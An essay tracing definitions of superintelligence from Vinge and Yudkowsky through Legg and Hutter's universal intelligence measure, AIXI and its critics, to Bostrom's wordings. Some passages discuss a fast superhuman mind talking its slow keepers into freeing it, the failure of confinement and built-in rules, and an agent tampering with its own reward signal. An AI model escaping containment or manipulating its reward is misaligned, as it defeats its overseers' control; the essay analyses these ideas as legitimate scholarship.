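Vinge told the magazine Locus in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* traces this use of the word in print to his January 1983 column in the magazine Omni. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This was partly a problem for novelists, who could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war held back progress in between. He later distinguished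 his idea from von Neumann's by its fundamental cause, which for Vinge is technology creating something smarter than people.

In the Omni column, people are still the creators. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described "entities" with greater than human intelligence, some of which might "wake up". "Entity" is broader than Good's "machine", and the standard is lower than his "far surpass", since Vinge requires only more than human intelligence and does not say by how much or at which activities. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. It is unclear from Vinge's wording whether that pair would count as such an entity, though it would not meet Good's definition.

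### The four routes

Vinge lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. They differ in where the thinking happens, and so in the kind of agent they would produce.

| Route | Where the thinking happens | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | Processors | Computational |
| A large network and its users "wake up" together | Processors and many brains | Mixture |
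| An interface joins a person to a computer so closely that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent | One brain and a computer | Mixture |
| Biologists improve the natural human intellect | One brain | Human-embodied |

The interface route has no sharp line between a human-embodied agent and a computational one. A woman with a cochlear implant hears through electronics, but all her thinking happens in her brain, so she is a human-embodied agent. If a computer also did her planning and stored memories for her, part of her mind would be software, and switching that software off would leave an ordinary person.

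Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason to expect success. His own account weakens this argument, because he says that the three routes involving computers depend largely on better hardware, so all three would probably fail together if hardware stalled.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that exceeds the human level simply by running faster. He illustrates it with a person confined to a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. For every 32 seconds that passed for the keepers, the prisoner would have a year to plan. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

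Strong superhumanity is more than a faster version of a human-equivalent mind. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrates the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed. He doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life, which would take less than nine hours at a million times normal speed, would add up to any human insight. He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

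The example works because a dog lacks something that extra time does not supply, but it does not show that people lack anything comparable. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies, the economist Robin Hanson argues that they may not. He says goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have general language and know a good deal about minds, so they should be able to understand much about minds more capable than theirs. This answers Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable well. It is less effective against strong superhumanity itself, since a student may follow a proof she could never have found.

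Max More, a philosopher who contributed to the same collection, doubts that the weak form would quickly lead to the strong one. In an interview that Elon University quotes, Vinge had called it "only a small leap" from machines as smart as people to machines smarter than anyone. But More argues that the world already contains many minds of human level, including cognitive scientists, and none has found a way to raise that level. He adds that faster minds would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people. His point about experiments is stronger than his point about existing minds, because a million-fold speed-up would give a few researchers more thinking time than the whole profession has had.

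### Why it would not be a tool

Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But rabbits did not build people or choose what people would want, an important difference that the comparison leaves out.

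Vinge also argues that locking the machine up would fail for the same reason the slow keepers would fail. Building rules into its mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots, would work only if the rules were strict. He thought strict rules would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. This second argument is about what people would choose to build, and it does not show that an obedient superhuman machine is impossible. Vinge himself describes such a machine, a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, as a wonderful dream.

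Another contributor to the 1998 collection questions whether superintelligent machines would try to dominate people, observing that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. Very intelligent entities might lack the inclination, or might want resources that people do not use. This is a fair objection to the claim that they would take over. Vinge's weaker claim, that such machines would not be people's tools, would still hold if the machines ignored people.

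### Intelligence amplification

Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought they were very likely much easier than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He argued that it should be easier to build on a working mind than to find out what a mind is and then build a complete one in a machine.

Some of Vinge's proposals needed only ordinary computers. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and programs, and office networks that would make a group more effective than its members. Others connected computers directly to the brain. A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick items from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous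 web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel without taking over an existing one would be much harder, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

These details count against his claim that amplification is easier. Amplification through a screen and keyboard is easy, but the person's own brain limits the speed. A faster link requires the kind of knowledge of the brain that amplification was supposed to make unnecessary.

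Vinge had also hoped that this route would prove safer, but concluded that he could not say it would. Amplifying the intelligence of individuals might create a sinister elite. People also inherit a deadly attitude to competition from millions of years of evolution, whereas an entity built from scratch might be much more benign.

### What "wake up" claims

Vinge uses "wake up" for several different events in his paper. A computer that is "awake" sounds conscious, but his predictions depend only on what the entity can do. He also imagines surprised researchers protesting that their earlier models were catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters, which would be emergence by training. A network that wakes up along with its users would be emergence by combination, but he names no mechanism for this.

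He comes closest at the end of the paper, when he suggests that people might one day distinguish self from others by "bandwidth of connection". The halves of a brain exchange information far faster than two people in conversation do, and if two people could share thoughts at that rate, it would be harder to say where one ended and the other began. But fast connections alone don't make one agent. Rival trading firms connect their computers to the same stock exchange with the fastest links they can get, and each still tries to profit at the others' expense.

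Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gives a more useful starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, points out that a mind which always chose whichever option came first in alphabetical order would not steer the world towards any particular state, because its actions would cancel one another out. Together with the definition of an agent and Dennett's test for goals, this suggests four conditions that a network would have to meet to count as one agent:

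- Information about the surroundings reaches the parts that act on them.
- The actions of the parts mostly add up towards some outcome.
- If something blocks that outcome, the parts change what they do and bring it about another way.
- Treating the outcome as the goal of the whole helps to predict what the network will do, beyond what the goals of the separate parts would predict.

The system that routes data across the internet comes close to meeting all four. When a cable breaks, routers update one another and send data by another path. Anyone who assumes that the network "wants" to deliver messages can predict this without knowing how routers work. A network can therefore be an agent in the sense that a thermostat is one. But engineers designed it to behave this way, and delivering messages is a very narrow ability.

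Taken together, the people and programs that use the internet do not meet the conditions. Spammers send messages that filters delete, and companies compete for the same customers. Vinge's example is USENET, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought computer systems would break under their own complexity without the help that USENET's "group mind" gave to the people who ran them. The help was real, but the habits of individual administrators, who asked questions when they were stuck and answered the ones they could, explain it just as well.

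A network that met all four conditions would count as a superhuman intelligence only if it were also more intelligent than a person. Adding computers and users might increase its capacity without making it more intelligent, just as more people can carry more bricks. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, so a network might become a single agent gradually over many years, rather than suddenly as the word "wake" implies. Vinge argues by analogy that such agents could arise unplanned, but whether they do is a matter for experiment.

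### His doubts and his dates

Vinge gave several reasons why the singularity might never happen. He cited the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human thought involves something no computation can reproduce. Penrose's argument is more relevant because it would limit what a machine could do. A machine without understanding in Searle's sense might still design a better machine, which is all that runaway improvement requires.

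Vinge also reports a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside biology, but disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. A minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most expected computers to match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which Vinge says could leave computers short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, a 1,000-fold gap would close in about 20 years, by 2012, and a ten-billion-fold gap in about 66 years, by 2058.

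Vinge expected that if pessimists such as Searle and Penrose were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Machines would be very powerful, but progress would end. Hardware has continued to improve, although this does not show that Searle or Penrose was wrong.

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, and "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. The end of Vinge's range is still four years away. In his abstract, he also predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. That prediction is harder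 to check because the means could exist before anyone had used them successfully.

### Seed AI

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalls reading a sentence about the singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996 he announced an essay that urged people to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Vinge about the easiest route. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) holds that developing AI is easier than enhancing human intelligence. "Algernon's Law", which he had named in his 1996 announcement, also counts against the biological route. It holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because evolution would otherwise have made the change already. The law leaves more room for enhancement than it seems to, and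 Yudkowsky himself presented it in a practical guide to enhancement. A brain that needed twice as much food, for example, would have seriously handicapped a hunter-gatherer but would hardly trouble someone who lives near a supermarket.

Yudkowsky's preferred route was a "seed AI", a term he says he invented. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology. It must be self-aware, but only in the sense of having a model of itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyses how limits on computation would restrict this process.

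Unlike Good's first machine, a seed AI starts out "dumber than human", yet it has to improve on code written by more intelligent people. Yudkowsky argues that this is possible because people are badly equipped for programming. In his view, they have a part of the brain for vision but none for code, so a programmer is like a blind painter. A program built to work on code might therefore program better than people while remaining worse at most other tasks. This is plausible for finding bugs or making a program run faster, but less so for deciding what a more intelligent program should do differently, where METR's speedrun test gives it little support.

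Yudkowsky wanted this project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Unlike Vinge's forecasts, these dates were deadlines. Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would arrive first and destroy humanity.

In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), Yudkowsky says that a seed AI's first complete thought should be "choreographed", meaning that the programmers plan exactly how it will happen. Later they might write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and put the program in a simulated world where the concept would be useful, to see whether it forms the concept again. If it did, the concept would have emerged through training, but in a setting the designers chose for that purpose. Once the program had rewritten itself in machine code, their work would become more like teaching.

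The designers of a seed AI also have to choose its goals. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was certainly not worried about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. By 2001 he insisted that its builders finish the work on its goals before a "hard takeoff", in which the AI improves itself well past the human level without significant further help. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* divides this work into three problems. *Content* is what the AI should decide in a particular case, *acquisition* is how it learns to decide well, and *structure* is what makes it want to learn. Yudkowsky thought endless lists of prohibitions were worse than useless without acquisition and structure. He thought the AI had to want to correct its programmers' mistakes, because they would almost certainly make some.

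Yudkowsky and Vinge both doubted that people could contain a superintelligence by force. Vinge concluded that nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, while Yudkowsky concluded that the goals had to be right beforehand and had to survive every rewrite. That requirement is hard to meet, because a program that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its goals. One contributor to the 1998 collection thought that a superintelligence would have no reason to change its most fundamental values and would keep those of its creators unless they made a serious mistake. The contributor saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into park benches, except that it is hard to see why anybody would build one.

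That reassurance depends on someone having chosen the goals. If a network woke up as Vinge describes, its goal would be whatever the actions of its parts added up to, and it could be as odd as park benches without anyone having wanted it. People might also not know before the change that there were any goals to check. Vinge thought people could still influence the outcome through the conditions they set beforehand, as they can with an avalanche, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

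## Defining intelligence by formula: Legg, Hutter and their critics, 2000 to 2026

Good required his machine to "far surpass" people and Vinge required his superhuman entities only to exceed them, but neither gave a way to measure the difference. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg tried to provide one with their universal intelligence measure, a formula that scores an agent by its average success over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The formula does not refer to people, so in principle it applies equally to a fly, a person and a superintelligence.

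### From psychologists' definitions to a measure

The IQ scale does not extend to machines. Psychologists first calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests compare a person with a population whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object that an IQ is always relative to some group. If machines joined the group, the average would move whenever somebody built a better machine. The questions are also unsuitable, because sums and memory for digits are trivial for a computer, and a program written only to answer IQ questions might get a respectable score while being almost useless at anything else.

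Legg and Hutter therefore looked for what psychologists' own definitions had in common. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they examined more than 70 definitions in all. They quote ten from psychologists, including Alfred Binet's "faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". In all ten, a person deals with some outside situation, and most also imply that the person is trying to succeed at something and that the situation is partly new. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They deliberately left out reasoning, planning and memory because they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that people lack.

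### The formula

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give any agent a goal. They used rewards, much as a trainer who can't explain a task to a dog in words gives it treats for doing the right thing. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good its situation is. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns the reward differs between environments.

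One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin came up heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads would be the better guess, right 64 per cent of the time compared with 32 per cent for one head. An intelligent player would notice the bias after several rounds and switch to guessing two heads.

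*V* is the total reward an agent can expect to collect in a given environment. The total depends on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly learns to get 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long they run. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, and *V* lies between 0 and 1.

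The formula covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

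*K*, short for Kolmogorov complexity, measures simplicity. The *K* of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, when the program is written for one fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short loop can print it. A long random string has a high *K* because almost no program shorter than the string itself will produce it. Each extra bit of *K* halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power −*K*. The score of an agent π is then

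*Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).*

Suppose there were only two environments, with *K* values of 3 and 5. Their weights would be 2⁻³, or 0.125, and 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031. Agent A gets the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, so it scores 0.125. Agent B gets 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second, so it scores 0.5 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.031, or about 0.094. A is more intelligent by this measure, even though B collects more reward in total.

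The second environment might have the shorter program on a different reference machine. The lower row of the table swaps the two *K* values and keeps the agents the same.

| *K* of the two environments | Score of A (values 1 and 0) | Score of B (values 0.5 and 1) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.125 | 0.094 | A |
| 5 and 3 | 0.031 | 0.141 | B |

### What a high score means

In Legg and Hutter's comparison of a few simple agents, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores below a very basic learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. Deep Blue scores lower because it does extremely well in one environment and badly almost everywhere else. This low score is consistent with Good's definition, which excludes a chess program.

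The formula also favours sensible behaviour over luck. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player answers yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has seen the pattern and says yes, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no and live. He does better in that game, but spotting the pattern helps in many simple environments, and these have most of the weight in the formula.

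That weighting has a drawback for defining superintelligence. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's, a difference of less than three typed characters, has about a millionth of the weight, so the score depends overwhelmingly on very simple environments. An environment that involved running a hospital would need a far longer program, so an agent might outscore every person alive and still be unable to run one. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They argue that a very high score would also require reasonable performance in many complex environments, but with weights this small it is hard to tell how high the score would have to be.

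### AIXI, the theoretical maximum

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 and from which the measure was later derived. At each step AIXI would do the following:

1. Take every program that could describe its environment and discard those that conflict with what it has observed so far.
2. Weight the remaining programs by simplicity, halving the weight for each extra bit.
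3. Work out the expected total reward of every possible plan under those weights.
4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, observe the result, and start again.

For example, suppose two environments remain, with *K* values of 3 and 5. Scaled to add up to 1, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left would give a reward of 0.5 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other, for an expected reward of 0.6. Going right would give 0.7 and 0, for an expected reward of 0.56. AIXI goes left, although right is better in the more probable environment. It may also choose an action that gives no immediate reward if the result would show which environment it is in.

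No computer can run this procedure. Confirming that a program is the shortest one with a given output requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop, and no general method can identify them all. Even if *K* were known, the third step would take too much computation. An agent with four possible actions, planning 50 steps ahead, has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of actions to compare, before counting the different ways the environment might respond.

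The score is uncomputable for the same reason, though researchers can approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large random sample of short programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, pursued the idea but warned that a practical test is not straightforward because the measure is "only asymptotically computable". An older test, the C-Test, replaces *K* with a computable version that also counts a program's running time, and has given plausible results with people. One of its questions asks for the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two sequences alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards two letters at a time. But the C-Test only measures prediction, while an agent also has to act.

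*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This makes the score easy to calculate, but somebody has to choose the tasks, which is the difficulty with IQ tests that the formula was meant to remove. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that existing approximations, though still impractical, suggest that universal intelligence is a continuous score which improves in principle with more computing and data, but only "given the right algorithms". Finding those algorithms is most of the problem. If the argument is correct, there is no special threshold at which a machine becomes superintelligent.

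Some researchers would not call AIXI intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI does not meet this definition because it has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter answer that people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not count as more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would even call an impossibly large table of ready-made answers intelligent if it worked in a wide range of environments. Their position is consistent for a definition of ability, but efficiency still matters to anyone asking which superintelligences could exist, because a machine that needs more computing power than the universe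 can supply will never be built.

### Legg's "Machine Super Intelligence"

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano, Legg (2008) described AIXI as "a theoretical model of a super intelligent agent" for two main reasons. Hutter had proved that AIXI's behaviour becomes optimal in any setting where this is possible for a completely general agent, and that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

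In this formal sense, a superintelligence is an agent at the top of a mathematical scale. Good and Vinge had instead started from human intelligence and required a machine to surpass it. Legg's approach lets mathematicians prove things about such an agent, which he thought had been the theory's main use so far. However, AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, cannot exist as a real machine, and identifying the maximum does not establish how far below it a machine could fall and still be superintelligent.

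Legg acknowledged that attempts to turn the theory of AIXI into working methods had produced "a mere shadow" of it. In one chapter of his thesis, he asks whether this was due to a lack of ingenuity or something deeper. His results point to fundamental constraints on how general and powerful a computable agent can be.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The reversal in the table of agents A and B is a serious difficulty, and Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They noted that switching machines adds at most the length of a translating program to any *K*, because any reference machine can use such a program to imitate any other. This is harmless for a system that only predicts a sequence, since a worse machine causes a limited number of extra mistakes. They expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to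 be minor as long as the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights can drastically change an agent's score. In one of their example environments, the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward for ever or no reward for ever. The weights can be set so that this environment counts for 99.9 per cent of the total. Any agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

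Their "dogmatic prior" causes a similar failure in AIXI itself. It starts with any fixed rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and gives a very large weight to an environment that looks ordinary while the agent obeys the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. If these weights put the expected reward for breaking the rule below 0.01, and AIXI expects 0.1 from obeying, it obeys and never finds out that the penalty doesn't exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that on some reference machines doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score, while an AIXI built with one reference machine can score close to the bottom on another.

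One objection is that these machines are rigged. Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can each imitate the other using a short translation program. By Leike and Hutter's figures, this might not exclude the dogmatic machine. With the threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translation program mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the rule, and "do nothing" is a very short rule. The proposal also leaves open which ordinary machine to use.

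A different remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, favoring those that currently seem more probable, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Such an agent would eventually test the threat. This is risky because some threats are real, and Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also improves only the agent, so the score still depends on the reference machine.

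*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions made in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple environments more weight. Legg and Hutter still need unequal weights of some kind, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method beats any other when every possible problem counts equally. The dispute is therefore over which environments should count more.

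Leike and Hutter also proved that every agent, including one that acts at random, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. For any agent, there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. This removes one of Legg's two reasons for calling AIXI superintelligent. It also means that no machine, however capable, could do at least as well as a person in every computable environment and better in some. Good's "all the intellectual activities" can therefore only mean activities that people recognise as worth doing, so a definition like his needs people to choose the tasks, even if the rest of it is mathematical.

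### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment are separate and exchange signals. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to a video game whose player, Alexei, sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. A real agent, whom they call Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same parts as everything else, so she can improve herself, and other things can damage her.

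AIXI resembles Alexei in all these respects. It is uncomputable, which lets it consider every computable environment but also means it could not exist inside any of them. The difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it matters most for a machine that rewrites itself, as Good and Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do. Such a machine has to reason about its own code, and Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong.

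In their example, a program that has access to its own code can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It first looks for a proof of what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, because it can prove this sentence: "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing." If the program found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this much about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself, so the program finds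 the proof.

People don't reason this way, and neither do most programs, but the example shows that a standard rule for choosing the best action can fail once the agent is part of what it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant accept that embedded agents are possible, since people are embedded agents, but they complain that no theory of how such agents should reason is as clear as the theory of AIXI.

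Legg and Hutter noticed a related problem with rewards. The universe does not provide them, and in people the equivalent signals, such as pain, arise inside the body. A perfect agent that could control its own reward signal would set it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest having a separate system observe the environment and reward the agent, but an embedded agent might be able to tamper with that system too.

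*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward signal with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible history of actions and observations. The environment sends only observations. The function must be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Otherwise there may be no best plan. For example, if pressing a button is worth more the longer the agent waits, but never pressing it is worth nothing, then whatever day the agent chooses, the next day would be better. Because the value depends on what the agent observes, false observations could still lead the agent to assign a high value.

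Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to turn the informal criticisms of AIXI into theorems. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and try to prove that it fails in the same ways. They also review how far variants of AIXI have come towards a theory of embedded agents. Hutter, who invented AIXI, has thus contributed to some of the strongest results against it, both here and in the 2015 proofs.

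Embedded agency has less force as an objection to the measure. A tester can run a program in a simulated game with clear inputs and outputs and record its score, whether or not the program could model the computer it runs on. But the score may poorly predict how the program would behave with access to its own code, its power supply and the people who test it.

### Software and the machine that runs it

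Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed. A program is a pattern of bits, and what it does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The same file may run a game on one processor and do nothing on another. Bennett calls the usual picture of AI "computational dualism", after René Descartes's view that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. Software takes the place of the mind, and hardware the place of the body. He argues that a claim that software is superintelligent is subjective if it doesn't specify what runs the software. As evidence, he cites Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's standing depends on the reference machine.

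The word "hardware" is broad here. The embodiment thesis holds that intelligence depends on a body that acts in the physical world, whereas Bennett allows thinking to take place in a single computer.

Bennett's alternative describes the mind as part of the environment, so when someone solves a sum with pen and paper, the pen and paper are part of the thinking. He also replaces simplicity with what he calls weakness. Among the rules that fit the known examples, a learner should prefer the one that also allows the most other cases. A visitor who learns that buses 14 and 24 go to the station could conclude that only those two buses do, or that every bus ending in 4 does. The second rule is weaker because it covers more buses. Bennett argues that the weakest rules are the most likely to hold in new tasks, and that this sets an objective upper limit on intelligent behaviour. He concludes that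 AGI will be safer, but more limited, than theorists have supposed.

Bennett is right that a program does nothing by itself. The usual remedy is to specify the computer that runs it, and the universal measure allows for this. Legg and Hutter define an agent by the actions it takes after each history of observations and rewards, and place no limits on what is inside it. A program together with its computer is therefore an agent, and so is a person pushing buttons. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* explicitly scores an algorithm and its hardware as a pair.

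His use of the 2015 proof is less convincing. The reference machine in the formula determines how much weight each environment gets, and is not the processor that runs the agent. Two computers that give the same outputs for the same inputs get the same score on a given reference machine, even if their designs are quite different. Leike and Hutter showed that the weights are a matter of choice, which would be just as true for a biological agent.

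Bennett's own limit also depends on choices. He assumes that all tasks are equally likely, reasoning that the environment does not favor any goal over another, and he counts the tasks within a fixed vocabulary that describes one part of the world, such as a particular computer. A different vocabulary would produce different tasks to count. His result is therefore objective once the vocabulary is fixed, much as Legg and Hutter's score is objective once the reference machine is fixed.

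## Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence, 1998 to 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in ordinary words and by comparison with people, whereas Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Bostrom changed his wording several times between 1998 and 2014, which also changed his answer to whether a large group could be a superintelligence.

### The wordings side by side

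Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) kept these fields but strengthened "much smarter" to "vastly outperforms". In a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) required the same margin in "every significant cognitive domain". The definition most people now quote comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

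| Year | Compared with | Fields | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| 2003 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Vastly better |
| 2009 | The best human brains | Every significant cognitive domain | Vastly better |
| 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better |

The first three versions compare the machine with the best individuals, as Good's "any man however clever" does. In the 2014 version, "humans" could mean typical adults, the best specialists in each field, or humanity as a whole. A machine that translates novels better than nearly every bilingual person but worse than the best literary translators would exceed humans in the first sense but not the second.

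Bostrom evidently set a high standard. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) says Bostrom thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The comparison gives an idea of the margin but no way to measure it, which is also the difficulty with Good's "far surpass".

Bostrom's definition is more lenient than Good's about the range of fields, because "practically every" allows a few exceptions and Good's "all" allows none. It is stricter in that it explicitly includes wisdom and social skills, which Good does not mention. A machine that excelled at physics but could never calm an angry customer would lack social skills, one of the fields Bostrom names.

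Bostrom's definitions don't specify what the intellect is made of. In 1998 he mentioned a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities, so the definition is broader than Good's "machine". In principle it could cover a person whose brain had somehow become good enough. He also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. None of the definitions mentions goals or acting without instructions.

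The 2003 paper does not count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence, because it was smart in only one narrow domain and even there was not vastly better than the best people.

### How much computing a brain needs

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom mainly tried to predict when computers would have as much raw processing power as a human brain, using two estimates of the brain's power.

Bostrom based the higher estimate of the brain's computing power on a count of its signals. He took the brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections, each carrying about 100 signals a second, with about 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower estimate, 10¹⁴ operations a second, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The retina picks out edges in an image, and so do robot vision programs. Moravec worked out how much computing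 the programs needed to match the retina and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 because Moravec counted only the computation needed to do the neurons' job, while the other method counts everything the neurons do. The lower figure is therefore useful only to someone who can replace a group of 1,000 neurons with much simpler software that does the same work. Bostrom recognized that if nobody could design that software without first building a whole artificial brain, the reduction in computation would come too late to help.

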